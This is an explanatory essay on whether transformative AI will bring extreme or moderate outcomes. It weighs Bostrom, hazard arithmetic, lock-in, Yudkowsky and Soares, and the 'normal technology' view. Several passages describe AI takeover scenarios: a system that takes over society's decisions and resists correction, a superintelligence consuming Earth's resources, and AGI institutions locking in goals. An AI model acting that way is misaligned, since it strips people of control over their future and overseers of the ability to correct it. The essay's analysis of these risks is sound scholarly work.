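# Will Transformative AI Lead to Extreme or Moderate Outcomes?

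## What counts as an extreme outcome

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Writers disagree about its likely outcome. Some expect a very good or very bad one, with little chance of anything in between. Others expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, much as electricity did, or to remake the world without making it especially good or bad. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "extreme", which people apply to a fast-growing economy, an unshakeable dictatorship and the death of everyone on Earth.

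### Transformative AI, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Most people who meet this definition underestimate the change it describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser suspects this is partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much milder change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the shift after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

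Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the term too loose and split it into three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare.
- Transformative AI could bring such change to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
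- Radically transformative AI would also be extreme enough to shift the measures by which people track human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that had seemed beyond reversal. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only precedents.

A change is practically irreversible, in their usage, if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

The labels can be confusing because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call their middle level "transformative", the word Open Philanthropy used for changes at the top level. Someone who compares AI with electricity already accepts that it is transformative in the middle sense, but doubts that it will be radically transformative. The dispute over extreme outcomes is mostly about radical transformation.

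Economists have used other thresholds for transformative AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites Ajeya Cotra's definition, which requires AI to make the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Each definition settles part of the question in advance. If AI must match the industrial revolution to count as transformative, its effects are huge by definition, and if it must raise growth to 20% or more, they are also fast by definition. The definitions leave open whether the result is good, who ends up in charge and how long it lasts.

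Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The term refers to what a system can do, while "transformative" refers to its effect on the world. The discussion forum LessWrong makes the same distinction on its reference page *Transformative AI*. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, and vice versa. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that many separate AI services could radically transform society if together they did most jobs, even if none had the full range of a human mind. A superintelligence would change very little if its owners kept it sealed off and never consulted it.

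An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three forms besides extinction. Humanity might never come near the highest level of technology open to it, might reach that level in a dismally flawed way, or might reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. A world whose technology permanently levelled off a little above today's would therefore be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's account, even if the people living in it noticed nothing wrong.

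It can be hard to say whether humanity has lost its "potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. Humanity has strictly kept its potential, because a better future is still possible, yet almost everyone would want to call the takeover a catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers to speak of an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). She also considers the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe", which at least roughly doubles that expected value. How bad extinction would be also depends on one's ethics. The loss is enormous if a world's value is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but less clear on views that judge outcomes by their effects on particular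 people, or that give relieving suffering far higher priority than creating happiness.

### Five senses of "extreme"

A moderate outcome lies within the range of past technological change and leaves most institutions, and human control, in place. An outcome can fall outside that range in size, speed, value, concentration of power or permanence. It can be extreme in one of these ways without being extreme in the others, though AI scenarios often combine them.

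The size of an outcome is how much the new world differs from the present one. If the economy became a thousand times larger, but the population stayed the same and people were about as content as they are now, the change would be vast but its value would be middling.

The speed of a change is separate from its size. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that electrification took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950, and that at ten times the pace it would have taken seven years. Factories and homes would have ended up with the same wiring. Very large changes can also be slow. The industrial revolution was as large a change as any in recorded history, yet on the estimates Davidson uses, the world economy did not grow by 3% a year until shortly after 1900.

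Value is how good or bad an outcome is, and an outcome can have extreme value without lasting. Greaves describes a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, all in torment. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after the year 2200 life goes on as before. She grants that the case is unrealistic, but it shows that an event could be as bad as extinction without affecting later centuries.

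Power can become concentrated even while the economy grows at a normal rate. A government that used AI surveillance to make organised dissent impossible would have changed politics profoundly, even if national income kept growing by 2% a year. Wealth can also become highly concentrated without extreme growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to assume very rapid AI progress. The typical forecast for 2050 was growth of only 3.5%, with the richest tenth of American households holding 80% of all wealth.

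Permanence is the easiest to overlook, since lasting changes can be slow or trivial. The QWERTY keyboard dates from an 1878 patent, and typists still use it although many people think other layouts are better. Electricity spread over decades, and no single year of the change was dramatic, but it can no longer be undone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that trying to do without electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people.

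### Why the time horizon matters

"AI will have moderate effects by 2040" and "AI will have extreme effects by 2300" can both be true. An economy that grows by 2% a year from 2026 is about a third larger in 2040. If it could sustain that rate until 2300, it would be about 227 times larger than in 2026, without growth ever accelerating.

An outcome can also change between 2040 and 2300. Growiec and Prettner describe a path on which AI takes over the main decisions in society, shares human goals at first and makes everyone rich. Side effects then build up unseen, or the goals turn out not to fit new conditions, and the system resists correction. This world might look like a great success in 2040 and have no people in it by 2300. An outcome can also become hard to avoid before anyone can see it. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative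 AI by 2036 included cases where the full effects were more or less settled by then but had not yet arrived.

Some of the disagreement in this field is therefore between people answering different questions. Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, Davidson considers growth up to 2100, and Bostrom is concerned with all, or almost all, future generations. Davidson recommends relying more on the steady growth of the past 150 years to forecast the near future, and giving more weight to the speeding up of growth over the past 10,000 years the further ahead one looks.

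### A world that tends to extremes and a forecaster who is unsure

A person may put high odds on extreme outcomes for two different reasons. The first is a belief that something in the world pushes events away from the middle. For example, a pencil balanced on its point will fall to one side or the other, and a physicist who knew everything about pencils would still expect it to fall. The second reason is ignorance. Bostrom treats the probability of a risk as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe for a visitor who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives inside. Whether a lion is there is already settled, and the visitor could find out with a good torch.

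Economic growth provides a worked case. Davidson contrasts a "standard story", in which growth continues at something like its recent rate, with an "explosive growth story", in which it passes 30% a year by 2100. Take a forecaster who cannot choose between them and gives 50% to growth of 2–3% and 50% to growth of 30%. With 2.5% as the middle of the lower range, the average is

0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.25%.

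The world economy would double in 20 to 30 years under the standard theory and in two or three under the explosive one. Neither theory predicts growth of 16% a year, which would double the economy in just under five years. The forecaster does not know which theory is right, so their beliefs form a bimodal distribution, with two peaks of probability and little between them. The peaks are not evidence that a mechanism drives economies towards one rate or the other.

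The average depends on whether one averages the growth rates or the resulting sizes of the economy. At the average rate of 16.25%, an economy would be about 20 times its starting size after twenty years. Averaging the sizes instead gives about 96 times, because the economy grows to 190 times its starting size in the explosive branch and 1.6 times in the ordinary one. A planner who prepared for either average would be preparing for an outcome that nobody forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not as single numbers to optimise around. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the wide range of growth forecasts to different assumptions, including how many tasks AI can take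 over and whether it speeds up innovation. Averaging the forecasts hides these assumptions, which further evidence could test.

To show that the world itself tends to extremes, we would need a reason why moderate outcomes are unstable. One possible reason is a feedback loop in which extra output pays for more AI, and more AI raises output by a growing percentage each year. The economy would then pass through 16% growth on the way to a higher rate. Whether such a loop exists depends on technology and economics, and we can't infer it from a forecaster's even odds.

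The result of assigning even odds also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Growiec and Prettner ask in turn whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether it later proves impossible to correct. One of their illustrative settings, which they call "radically agnostic", gives each answer a probability of one half. This makes the probability of disaster about 19% and of lasting abundance about 6%. The other 75% goes to the two branches without a takeover, in which growth rises somewhat or hardly at all. Extreme outcomes therefore have a total probability of only a quarter, compared with the half assigned by the equally ignorant two-theory forecaster.

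### When a larger impact means a wider spread

Bostrom writes that as human powers expand, so does the scale of their possible consequences, good and bad. But a more powerful technology implies a more polarised future only if we are unsure whether it will do good or harm.

Suppose a technology has an effect of size *M*, which is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. The standard deviation of the outcome's value, a common measure of spread, is 2*M*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is 50%, the spread equals *M*, so doubling the technology's power doubles the spread. When *p* is 90%, the spread is 0.6*M*, and when the sign is certain, the spread is zero however large *M* is. For example, making a vaccine known to be safe ten times more effective does not make it a gamble. Uncertainty about *M* would add some spread, but the outcomes of a technology known to be good would still range only from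 good to better.

Greaves reaches a related result for events that matter enormously to humanity's future. While the chance of a hugely valuable development is well away from 0 and 1, its success counts as a eucatastrophe and its failure as a catastrophe. Once success is nearly certain, it is close to the status quo, so only failure would be a great change. The case for a polarised future therefore requires both that AI will have very large effects and that nobody can yet be confident whether they will be good or bad.

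### Three views and four disputed points

Some writers think the middle ground cannot last, and that humanity will eventually either lose its future or secure a very good one. Others see AI as an ordinary technology that will spread as fast as people and institutions adapt to it and will stay under their control. Still others expect AI to transform the world and humanity to survive, but think the result will probably fall far short of the best possible outcome.

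People who expect extreme outcomes and people who expect moderate ones disagree on four points. The first is whether AI that does AI research would keep accelerating its own progress or be held back by bottlenecks, slow steps that limit the whole process. The second is whether a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would produce a slightly wrong result or a disastrous one. The third is whether people expect stability because the evidence supports it or because they are biased towards it. The fourth is how well people can use intuitions formed on familiar technologies to predict the effects of one more capable than any of them.

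## The case that the middle ground cannot last

One argument for extreme outcomes depends more on time than on AI. Humanity is neither extinct nor safe from extinction, and each year there is some chance that it will become one or the other. Extinction is permanent, and safety might be too, if a civilisation truly achieved it. The further ahead one looks, then, the less likely humanity is to still be in between. AI could bring either outcome sooner.

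### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, divides the long-run possibilities into four families:

- Extinction means that the human species dies out and leaves no successor.
- Recurrent collapse means that world civilisation falls and recovers over and over, without end.
- A plateau means that technology stays at today's level, or rises somewhat further and then stops for good.
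- Posthumanity means that technological or economic development radically changes the human condition.

Bostrom would call a civilisation posthuman if it had a huge population, very long lives or control over what people's senses take in, even if their bodies were unaltered. A civilisation that took ten thousand years to get there would be as posthuman as one that arrived through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. The change does not have to be good, either. Bostrom uses the term "technological development" rather than "progress" because greater capability does not always make life better.

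Bostrom argues against the two middle outcomes, recurrent collapse and a plateau, because he finds few plausible ways that humanity could stay in either condition for tens of thousands of years.

### What could hold technology still

Bostrom thinks it implausible that humanity will stay in its current condition. Humanity would have had to reach its final condition just when that condition was changing fastest. Stasis would also break long-established trends. In 2007, he calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. That implies growth of more than 4% a year, which is generous, but even 3% would make the economy about 16 times larger by 2100.

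Bostrom also lists technologies that seem physically possible and would change human life. If medicine could keep people's yearly risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's, they would live for about a thousand years on average. He asks anyone who doubts such inventions whether they think the inventions are impossible or just far off, since ten thousand years is plenty of time to develop those that are far off.

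A plateau somewhat above today's level avoids the coincidence of timing, but something must still stop progress. The laws of physics could set a limit, though Bostrom sees no law that rules out a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty is a more plausible obstacle. If people could solve each problem, even a long series of hard ones would only delay a posthuman condition. For the barrier to be permanent, the necessary systems would have to be so complicated and so sensitive to mistakes that engineers could neither build them by trial and error nor test their parts separately. The barrier would also have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

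Humanity could also choose to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that if governments enforced it through mind control or total surveillance, human life might change so much that it would count as posthuman anyway.

His case depends on a premise he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research never effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring. The conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might stay out of reach however long people worked on it. It could also be true but irrelevant if research stops.

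Even if Bostrom is right, some things could stay as they are. He accepts that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, as Francis Fukuyama argued, even as people's lives change beyond recognition. His argument also has no timeline, so it is compatible with AI having moderate effects over the next fifty years.

### Why endless collapse needs fine tuning

Every collapse in the historical record was local, and other societies carried on. To trap humanity, a cycle of collapse would have to bring down civilisation everywhere, and do so again after every recovery. Its cause must be strong enough to defeat every advanced civilisation, including those that know their history and prepare, but too weak ever to kill everyone. If luck or skill could get a civilisation past the danger, one eventually would. Bostrom concludes that endless collapse needs "a carefully calibrated homeostatic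 mechanism", which would keep civilisation between two limits like a thermostat. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, the chance that the pattern survived twenty cycles would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The cycles could be very long, however. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) find it persuasive that a global catastrophe is unlikely to cause extinction without one decisive blow, since estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population range from 150 to 40,000 people. Survivors who still had seeds and libraries might soon farm again. If they lost agriculture, they might have to wait for a warm spell between ice ages, which comes about once in 100,000 years. Humans have probably been mentally capable of farming for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That period included three warm spells, and humans took up farming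 in only one. A collapsed civilisation could therefore spend a very long time in the middle ground, though few people would call its condition moderate.

### The status quo and the balance beam

Baum and colleagues use a different list of futures from Bostrom's, consisting of a lasting status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They too think the status quo is unlikely to continue. Some of their reasons apply only over very long periods and don't bear on what AI will do in the next few centuries. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in between a few hundred million and a few billion years, and the planet's record of mass extinctions makes it improbable that present-day civilisation will last another billion years.

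The other reasons given for thinking the middle ground cannot last are that technology and society are changing fast, and that agriculture and industry have already redirected history. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are evidence that large changes happen. They are weaker evidence that humanity is about to leave the middle ground, because people were neither extinct nor safe after either revolution.

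What counts as leaving the status quo is also unclear. Baum and colleagues note that "status quo" could mean the present state of the world, its present rate of change, or the way that rate is changing. They count the full range of the United Nations' population projections for 2100, from about 9.5 billion to about 13.5 billion people, as status quo. They concede that they may be underestimating present-day civilisation, which may be unusually good at avoiding or surviving disasters, and that radical inventions may never come. But they think it is at least as easy to overestimate civilisation's durability, because everyone who judges it does so from inside.

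Tim Urban turned the idea into a popular image in 2015, on his blog Wait But Why. He pictured species wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and "species immortality", in which a species can no longer be wiped out, on the other. So far 99.9% of species have fallen off on the side of extinction, and none on Earth has been intelligent enough to fall the other way. Urban thinks superintelligence would make that possible, and would shake the beam so hard that humanity would probably fall off on one side or the other.

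Urban calls both sides "attractor states" and credits Bostrom with the idea. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom treats only extinction as permanent. He allows that a posthuman civilisation might fall back into the human condition, although he thinks the yearly chance of this could decline over time.

The word "attractor" also blurs two ideas. In mathematics, an attractor draws in whatever comes near it. An absorbing state is one that is never left once entered, and it need not draw anything in. If people wander about a dark field with a hole they cannot climb out of, more of them will end up in it the longer they wander, even though the hole does not pull them in. The argument that the middle ground cannot last requires only absorbing states.

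### The arithmetic of yearly hazards

Let *p* be the chance per year that humanity goes extinct and *q* the chance per year that it reaches lasting safety. These are hazard rates, which means that they apply only if neither event has happened yet. If both stay constant, the chance of still being in between after *t* years is

(1 − *p* − *q*)^*t*.

This number shrinks towards zero however small *p* and *q* are, provided that they are not both zero. Of the probability that leaves the middle each year, extinction takes *p* parts and safety *q* parts, so the chance of having gone extinct by year *t* is

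*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*t*].

Suppose the yearly chance of extinction, *p*, is 0.1% and the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety, *q*, is 0.2%. After 1,000 years, there is a 32% chance that humanity is extinct, a 63% chance that it is safe and a 5% chance that it is still in between. In the long run, the chance of extinction approaches one third and the chance of safety approaches two thirds.

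The value of *p* is a guess, with some support from published estimates. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its chance of surviving the 21st century at no better than 50%. If the risk is the same every year, these estimates come to about 0.07% and at least 0.7% a year. Leslie's figure depends partly on a disputed argument from probability theory, and Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is great are more likely to write books about it. There is even less evidence about *q*, because no species has ever reached lasting safety.

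AI might raise both the risk of extinction and the chance of reaching safety. If each becomes ten times larger, the probability of still being in the middle falls to about 5% after only 100 years, but the final split is still one third extinction and two thirds safety. If AI raises only the risk of extinction tenfold, the eventual probability of extinction is 83%. If it raises only the chance of reaching safety tenfold, the eventual probability of safety is 95%. The sum of the two rates determines how soon the middle empties, and their ratio determines the final split, so a person could be confident that AI will bring an extreme outcome sooner without knowing which one it makes more likely.

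Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give a reason to expect the dangers to grow. Societies have always held incompatible goals, and have survived partly because events moved slowly and a failure in one place or one part of the economy often stayed there. Highly capable AI would speed up decisions and tie economies, governments and armies more closely together, leaving less time to correct a mistake. This might weaken nuclear deterrence, which they regard as a fragile balance that depends on constant vigilance. They describe mechanisms but don't estimate whether the hazard would double or grow a hundredfold. They also don't discuss *q*, which faster science and better planning could raise too.

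### What happens if the hazards fall

The formula assumes that hazards will be the same next century as this century. Bostrom avoids this assumption by saying that a cycle of collapse will certainly end unless the chance of breaking out of it falls towards zero fast enough. The same condition applies to any period spent in the middle ground.

Suppose the total hazard is 1% in the first year and halves every 50 years. The yearly hazards then add up to about 0.73 over all future years, so the chance of never leaving the middle is about 48%. If the hazard in year *t* is instead 1/(99 + *t*), it also starts at 1% but falls more slowly, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The chance of still being in the middle after *t* years is then 99/(99 + *t*), which goes to zero.

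| Total yearly hazard | Still in the middle after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.3% | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| Constant at 3% | 5% | practically 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Starts at 1%, each halving takes twice as long | 50% | 9% | 0% |

Whether the middle can last therefore depends on how quickly the hazards fall, and nobody has measured that. Bostrom gives several reasons why the danger of extinction might drop after the next few centuries. Superintelligent planners could foresee threats, colonies in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and any invention that was going to destroy humanity would already have done so. The first two reasons describe a civilisation that has reached safety, so they explain how humanity might permanently leave the middle.

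The middle ground can last only if the chance of reaching safety falls along with the chance of extinction. This could happen if technology stopped producing new dangers and new protections. Bostrom thinks a plateau is more able to last than a cycle of collapse for roughly this reason, since a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might choose to keep everything as it was.

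The hazard could also be close to zero already. A forecaster who gives even odds to a constant annual hazard of 0.3% and to no hazard at all should expect a 52% chance that humanity is still in the middle ground after 1,000 years. If it is, the forecaster should be about 95% sure that there was never a hazard. Confidence that the middle ground cannot last should therefore be no higher than confidence that the hazard is real and does not fade.

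### Whether lasting safety can exist

The arithmetic also assumes that safety is permanent. If a safe civilisation instead has a 0.01% chance per year of returning to the middle, extinction is the only permanent state, and humanity is certain to reach it eventually. With *p* at 0.1% and *q* at 0.2%, humanity would last about 21,000 years on average, with about 20,000 spent in safety and 1,000 in the middle.

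Something therefore has to make an outcome permanent, and the usual candidate is lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed so firmly that they last for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, counted lock-in among the weakest points in his essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

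In a later and much fuller treatment, *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

The institution would first have to remember its goals. Future readers of a written constitution have to guess how it applies to cases its drafters never imagined, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of the founders' wishes and answer questions about new cases. Digital copying can keep such a record intact almost indefinitely. If each copy of the data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. Copies in different places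 also protect the record against fires and earthquakes.

The institution would then have to keep the same goals, which is harder because an AI that learns from experience may come to value different things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for each important decision, or take a majority vote among systems with different histories. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate internal drift in the institution's goals, but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of it.

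Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues consider one set up by agreement among a large majority of the world's economic and military powers, and able to watch everyone else closely enough to stop rivals from arming. Past regimes fell to invasion, succession struggles and revolt. An institution with no foreign rivals, no ageing leaders and no human soldiers who might change sides would avoid these threats. The evidence on ageing is mixed, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

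They argue that the scheme is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. The scheme requires people to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also requires one dominant institution, because a world of several armed powers could still destroy itself in a war even if each power had perfectly loyal AI. They name alien civilisations as the most likely thing to disrupt a dominant institution's trillion-year plan.

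Lock-in is also a problem for the claim that the middle ground cannot last. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Such a society would be one of Bostrom's plateaus with an enforcement mechanism. It adds a third permanent outcome to the calculation. If the yearly chance of freezing the world near its present level were 0.1%, with *p* and *q* as before, the eventual probabilities would be 25% for extinction, 50% for lasting safety and 25% for permanent stagnation.

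People in a frozen world might live much as we do, but their world would still be extreme because it would be permanent and power would probably be concentrated. Lasting safety could also be a bad extreme, since an institution that made extinction impossible could make cruelty permanent. For this reason, *q*, the chance of reaching security, should not be read as the chance of a good future.

### Survival without a good outcome

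In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence soon would make extinction far more likely than any other outcome. They expect humanity to die as the AI uses up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal, even if the AI hates no one.

On the book's website, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* discusses what would follow if this forecast were wrong. It compares humanity to someone about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might invent a cure in time, but one that left the patient paralysed from the neck down. It argues that people who survived a superintelligence that had not set out to benefit them would probably not live in a pleasant, slightly altered version of the present. The AI would decide how much land and energy they got, and whether to keep providing it.

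The comparison clarifies what they believe but gives little evidence for it, because it assumes that AI is poison. The evidence would have to come from their wider argument that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals would have little reason to preserve what people value. There is reason to assume that survivors would be worse off only if that argument is right. In that case, humanity could survive without having a good future, so "humanity survives" would no longer describe a middle outcome.

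Their forecast is also conditional. They want the international community to stop the AI industry, so they must think humanity can choose to stay in the middle for a while longer. Bostrom's objections to a permanent ban on technology would apply to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but a temporary ban could still help by lowering *p* for long enough for people to find a safer route to *q*.

### What ecology suggests about unequal species

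A different reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that, in nature, a stronger species seldom exterminates a weaker one just because it can. Unequal species often settle into one of three arrangements.

- In mutualism, both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys' presence helps them to catch rodents. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops.
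- In avoidance, each side finds it cheaper to keep away than to fight. Swimmers who meet jellyfish usually move to another part of the sea, and nobody has tried to rid the oceans of them.
- In indifference, the stronger side pays no attention. Most people go through life without giving a thought to plankton.

On this view, greater intelligence does not by itself make extermination more likely. A highly capable AI could destroy humanity more easily than a less capable one, but it could also avoid people more easily or find more ways to trade with them. Humans cannot hire ants to inspect narrow pipes because they have no way to explain the job to them, whereas an AI could explain a job to a human. A weaker side can also inflict losses in a fight, which gives the stronger side a reason to share.

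These are real possibilities, and they count against anyone who goes straight from "the AI will have different goals" to "everyone will die". But the examples do not show that coexistence is the likely result. Humans barely compete with most of the species they leave alone. People rarely need the space where plankton live, for instance. A better comparison would be a rainforest that farmers want to clear. The farmers are indifferent to most of the plants and animals there, but many die anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die in the same way, as a side effect of an AI pursuing its own goals. A count of present-day relationships between species also leaves out those that competition has already driven extinct.

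The peaceful arrangements also depend on limits. People protect bees because they have no cheap substitute for them, and they avoid jellyfish because clearing the oceans would be very expensive. A system far more capable than humans might replace any services humans offered and overcome any resistance. Greater capability makes every option easier, but not necessarily by the same amount. Anyone who assumes that the balance between the options stays the same is assigning odds from ignorance, much like the forecaster who gives 50% to each of two theories of growth.

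If the analogy does hold, an AI would keep people as people keep cats. Cats no longer have to hunt, and many seem to do well. People might likewise live longer and more comfortably than they do now, but they would have lost control of their own future. Even the most encouraging comparison from ecology therefore points to an extreme outcome, though a mild one. People who expect a moderate outcome have to argue that AI will never surpass humans as far as humans surpass cats, or that people will stay in charge of it even if it does.

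## The case that AI will be an ordinary technology

Anyone who expects a moderate outcome needs a reason to think that AI will not surpass human beings, or that people will keep control of it if it does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give both reasons. They regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as incoherent, and they think people can keep AI as a tool without drastic new laws or scientific breakthroughs.

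Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect the change it brings to take decades and to leave people and organisations in charge. A normal technology can still have large effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan has since compared AI in scale to the industrial revolution, which makes it transformative even by Open Philanthropy's demanding definition. They also expect familiar drawbacks, such as inequality. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

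Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they do not know what will follow the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today's. They argue that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but would have wasted time trying to predict computers. A reader could therefore accept both their account of the next few decades and Bostrom's claim about the next ten thousand years.

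### Four steps between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the standard theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four steps. First, researchers invent a method that gives AI a new capability. Companies then build the capability into a product. People begin to use the product and learn what it is good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adjust to it. Benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so society will not necessarily change faster if invention speeds up.

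In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan traces software through these steps. Language models got better at writing code, companies turned them into coding agents that write and correct programs for a user, and programmers moved from casual experiments to more careful ways of working. The last step has barely begun, even in software. Narayanan guesses that it might end with every team having its own custom software instead of products that serve billions, and he expects it to take decades.

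Different things limit how fast each step can go. Invention is slow wherever AI has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let engineers test on harder roads, which gave them better data. But this took more than two decades, because crashes are dangerous and engineers could widen the tests only a little at a time. To learn more about drugs or economic policy, AI might have to experiment on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let developers quickly increase the number of such experiments.

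Poor reliability is often the obstacle to good AI products. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company could give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but could hardly let the second do anything important unsupervised. Narayanan's team found no agent benchmark that distinguished between them. In the team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

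Users also take time to learn. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence for their view. But they also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove the need for users to learn.

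Institutions are the slowest to change. Early factories ran on one large steam engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. Owners who just replaced the engine with electric power were disappointed. The gains came once they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. This also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers, and it took 40 years. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

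The slow steps in a process also limit how much is gained by speeding up the others. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. He estimates that writing the code is about a third of the work. If AI did that part instantly, engineers would still need two thirds of the time, so they could produce at most 1.5 times as much. This limit holds only while people do the other parts. Narayanan thinks those parts may even grow as code gets easier to produce, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will learn to do them.

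### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but far more power, because they have inherited knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. Narayanan therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people equipped with AI.

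Conditions outside the computer also limit what a capable AI can achieve. A system that designed a cancer drug in an afternoon would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Other limits come from the task itself. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however good the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a surprising number of tasks have such limits, and that skilled people already perform close to them. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

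Their best-known critics are the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people have repeatedly mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible. In 1980, an observer would have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. In 2010, they would have thought the same of the best individual forecasters, and in 2020, of teams of those forecasters.

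Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought the limit was fixed, since better polls and better training raise it. They claim that enormous amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, so trained people with fairly simple tools can get close to the best achievable accuracy. This position is consistent, but it could make the prediction hard to refute, because a team allowed to use any AI can always match the AI by copying its answers. The prediction can be properly tested only if the team is limited to simple tools.

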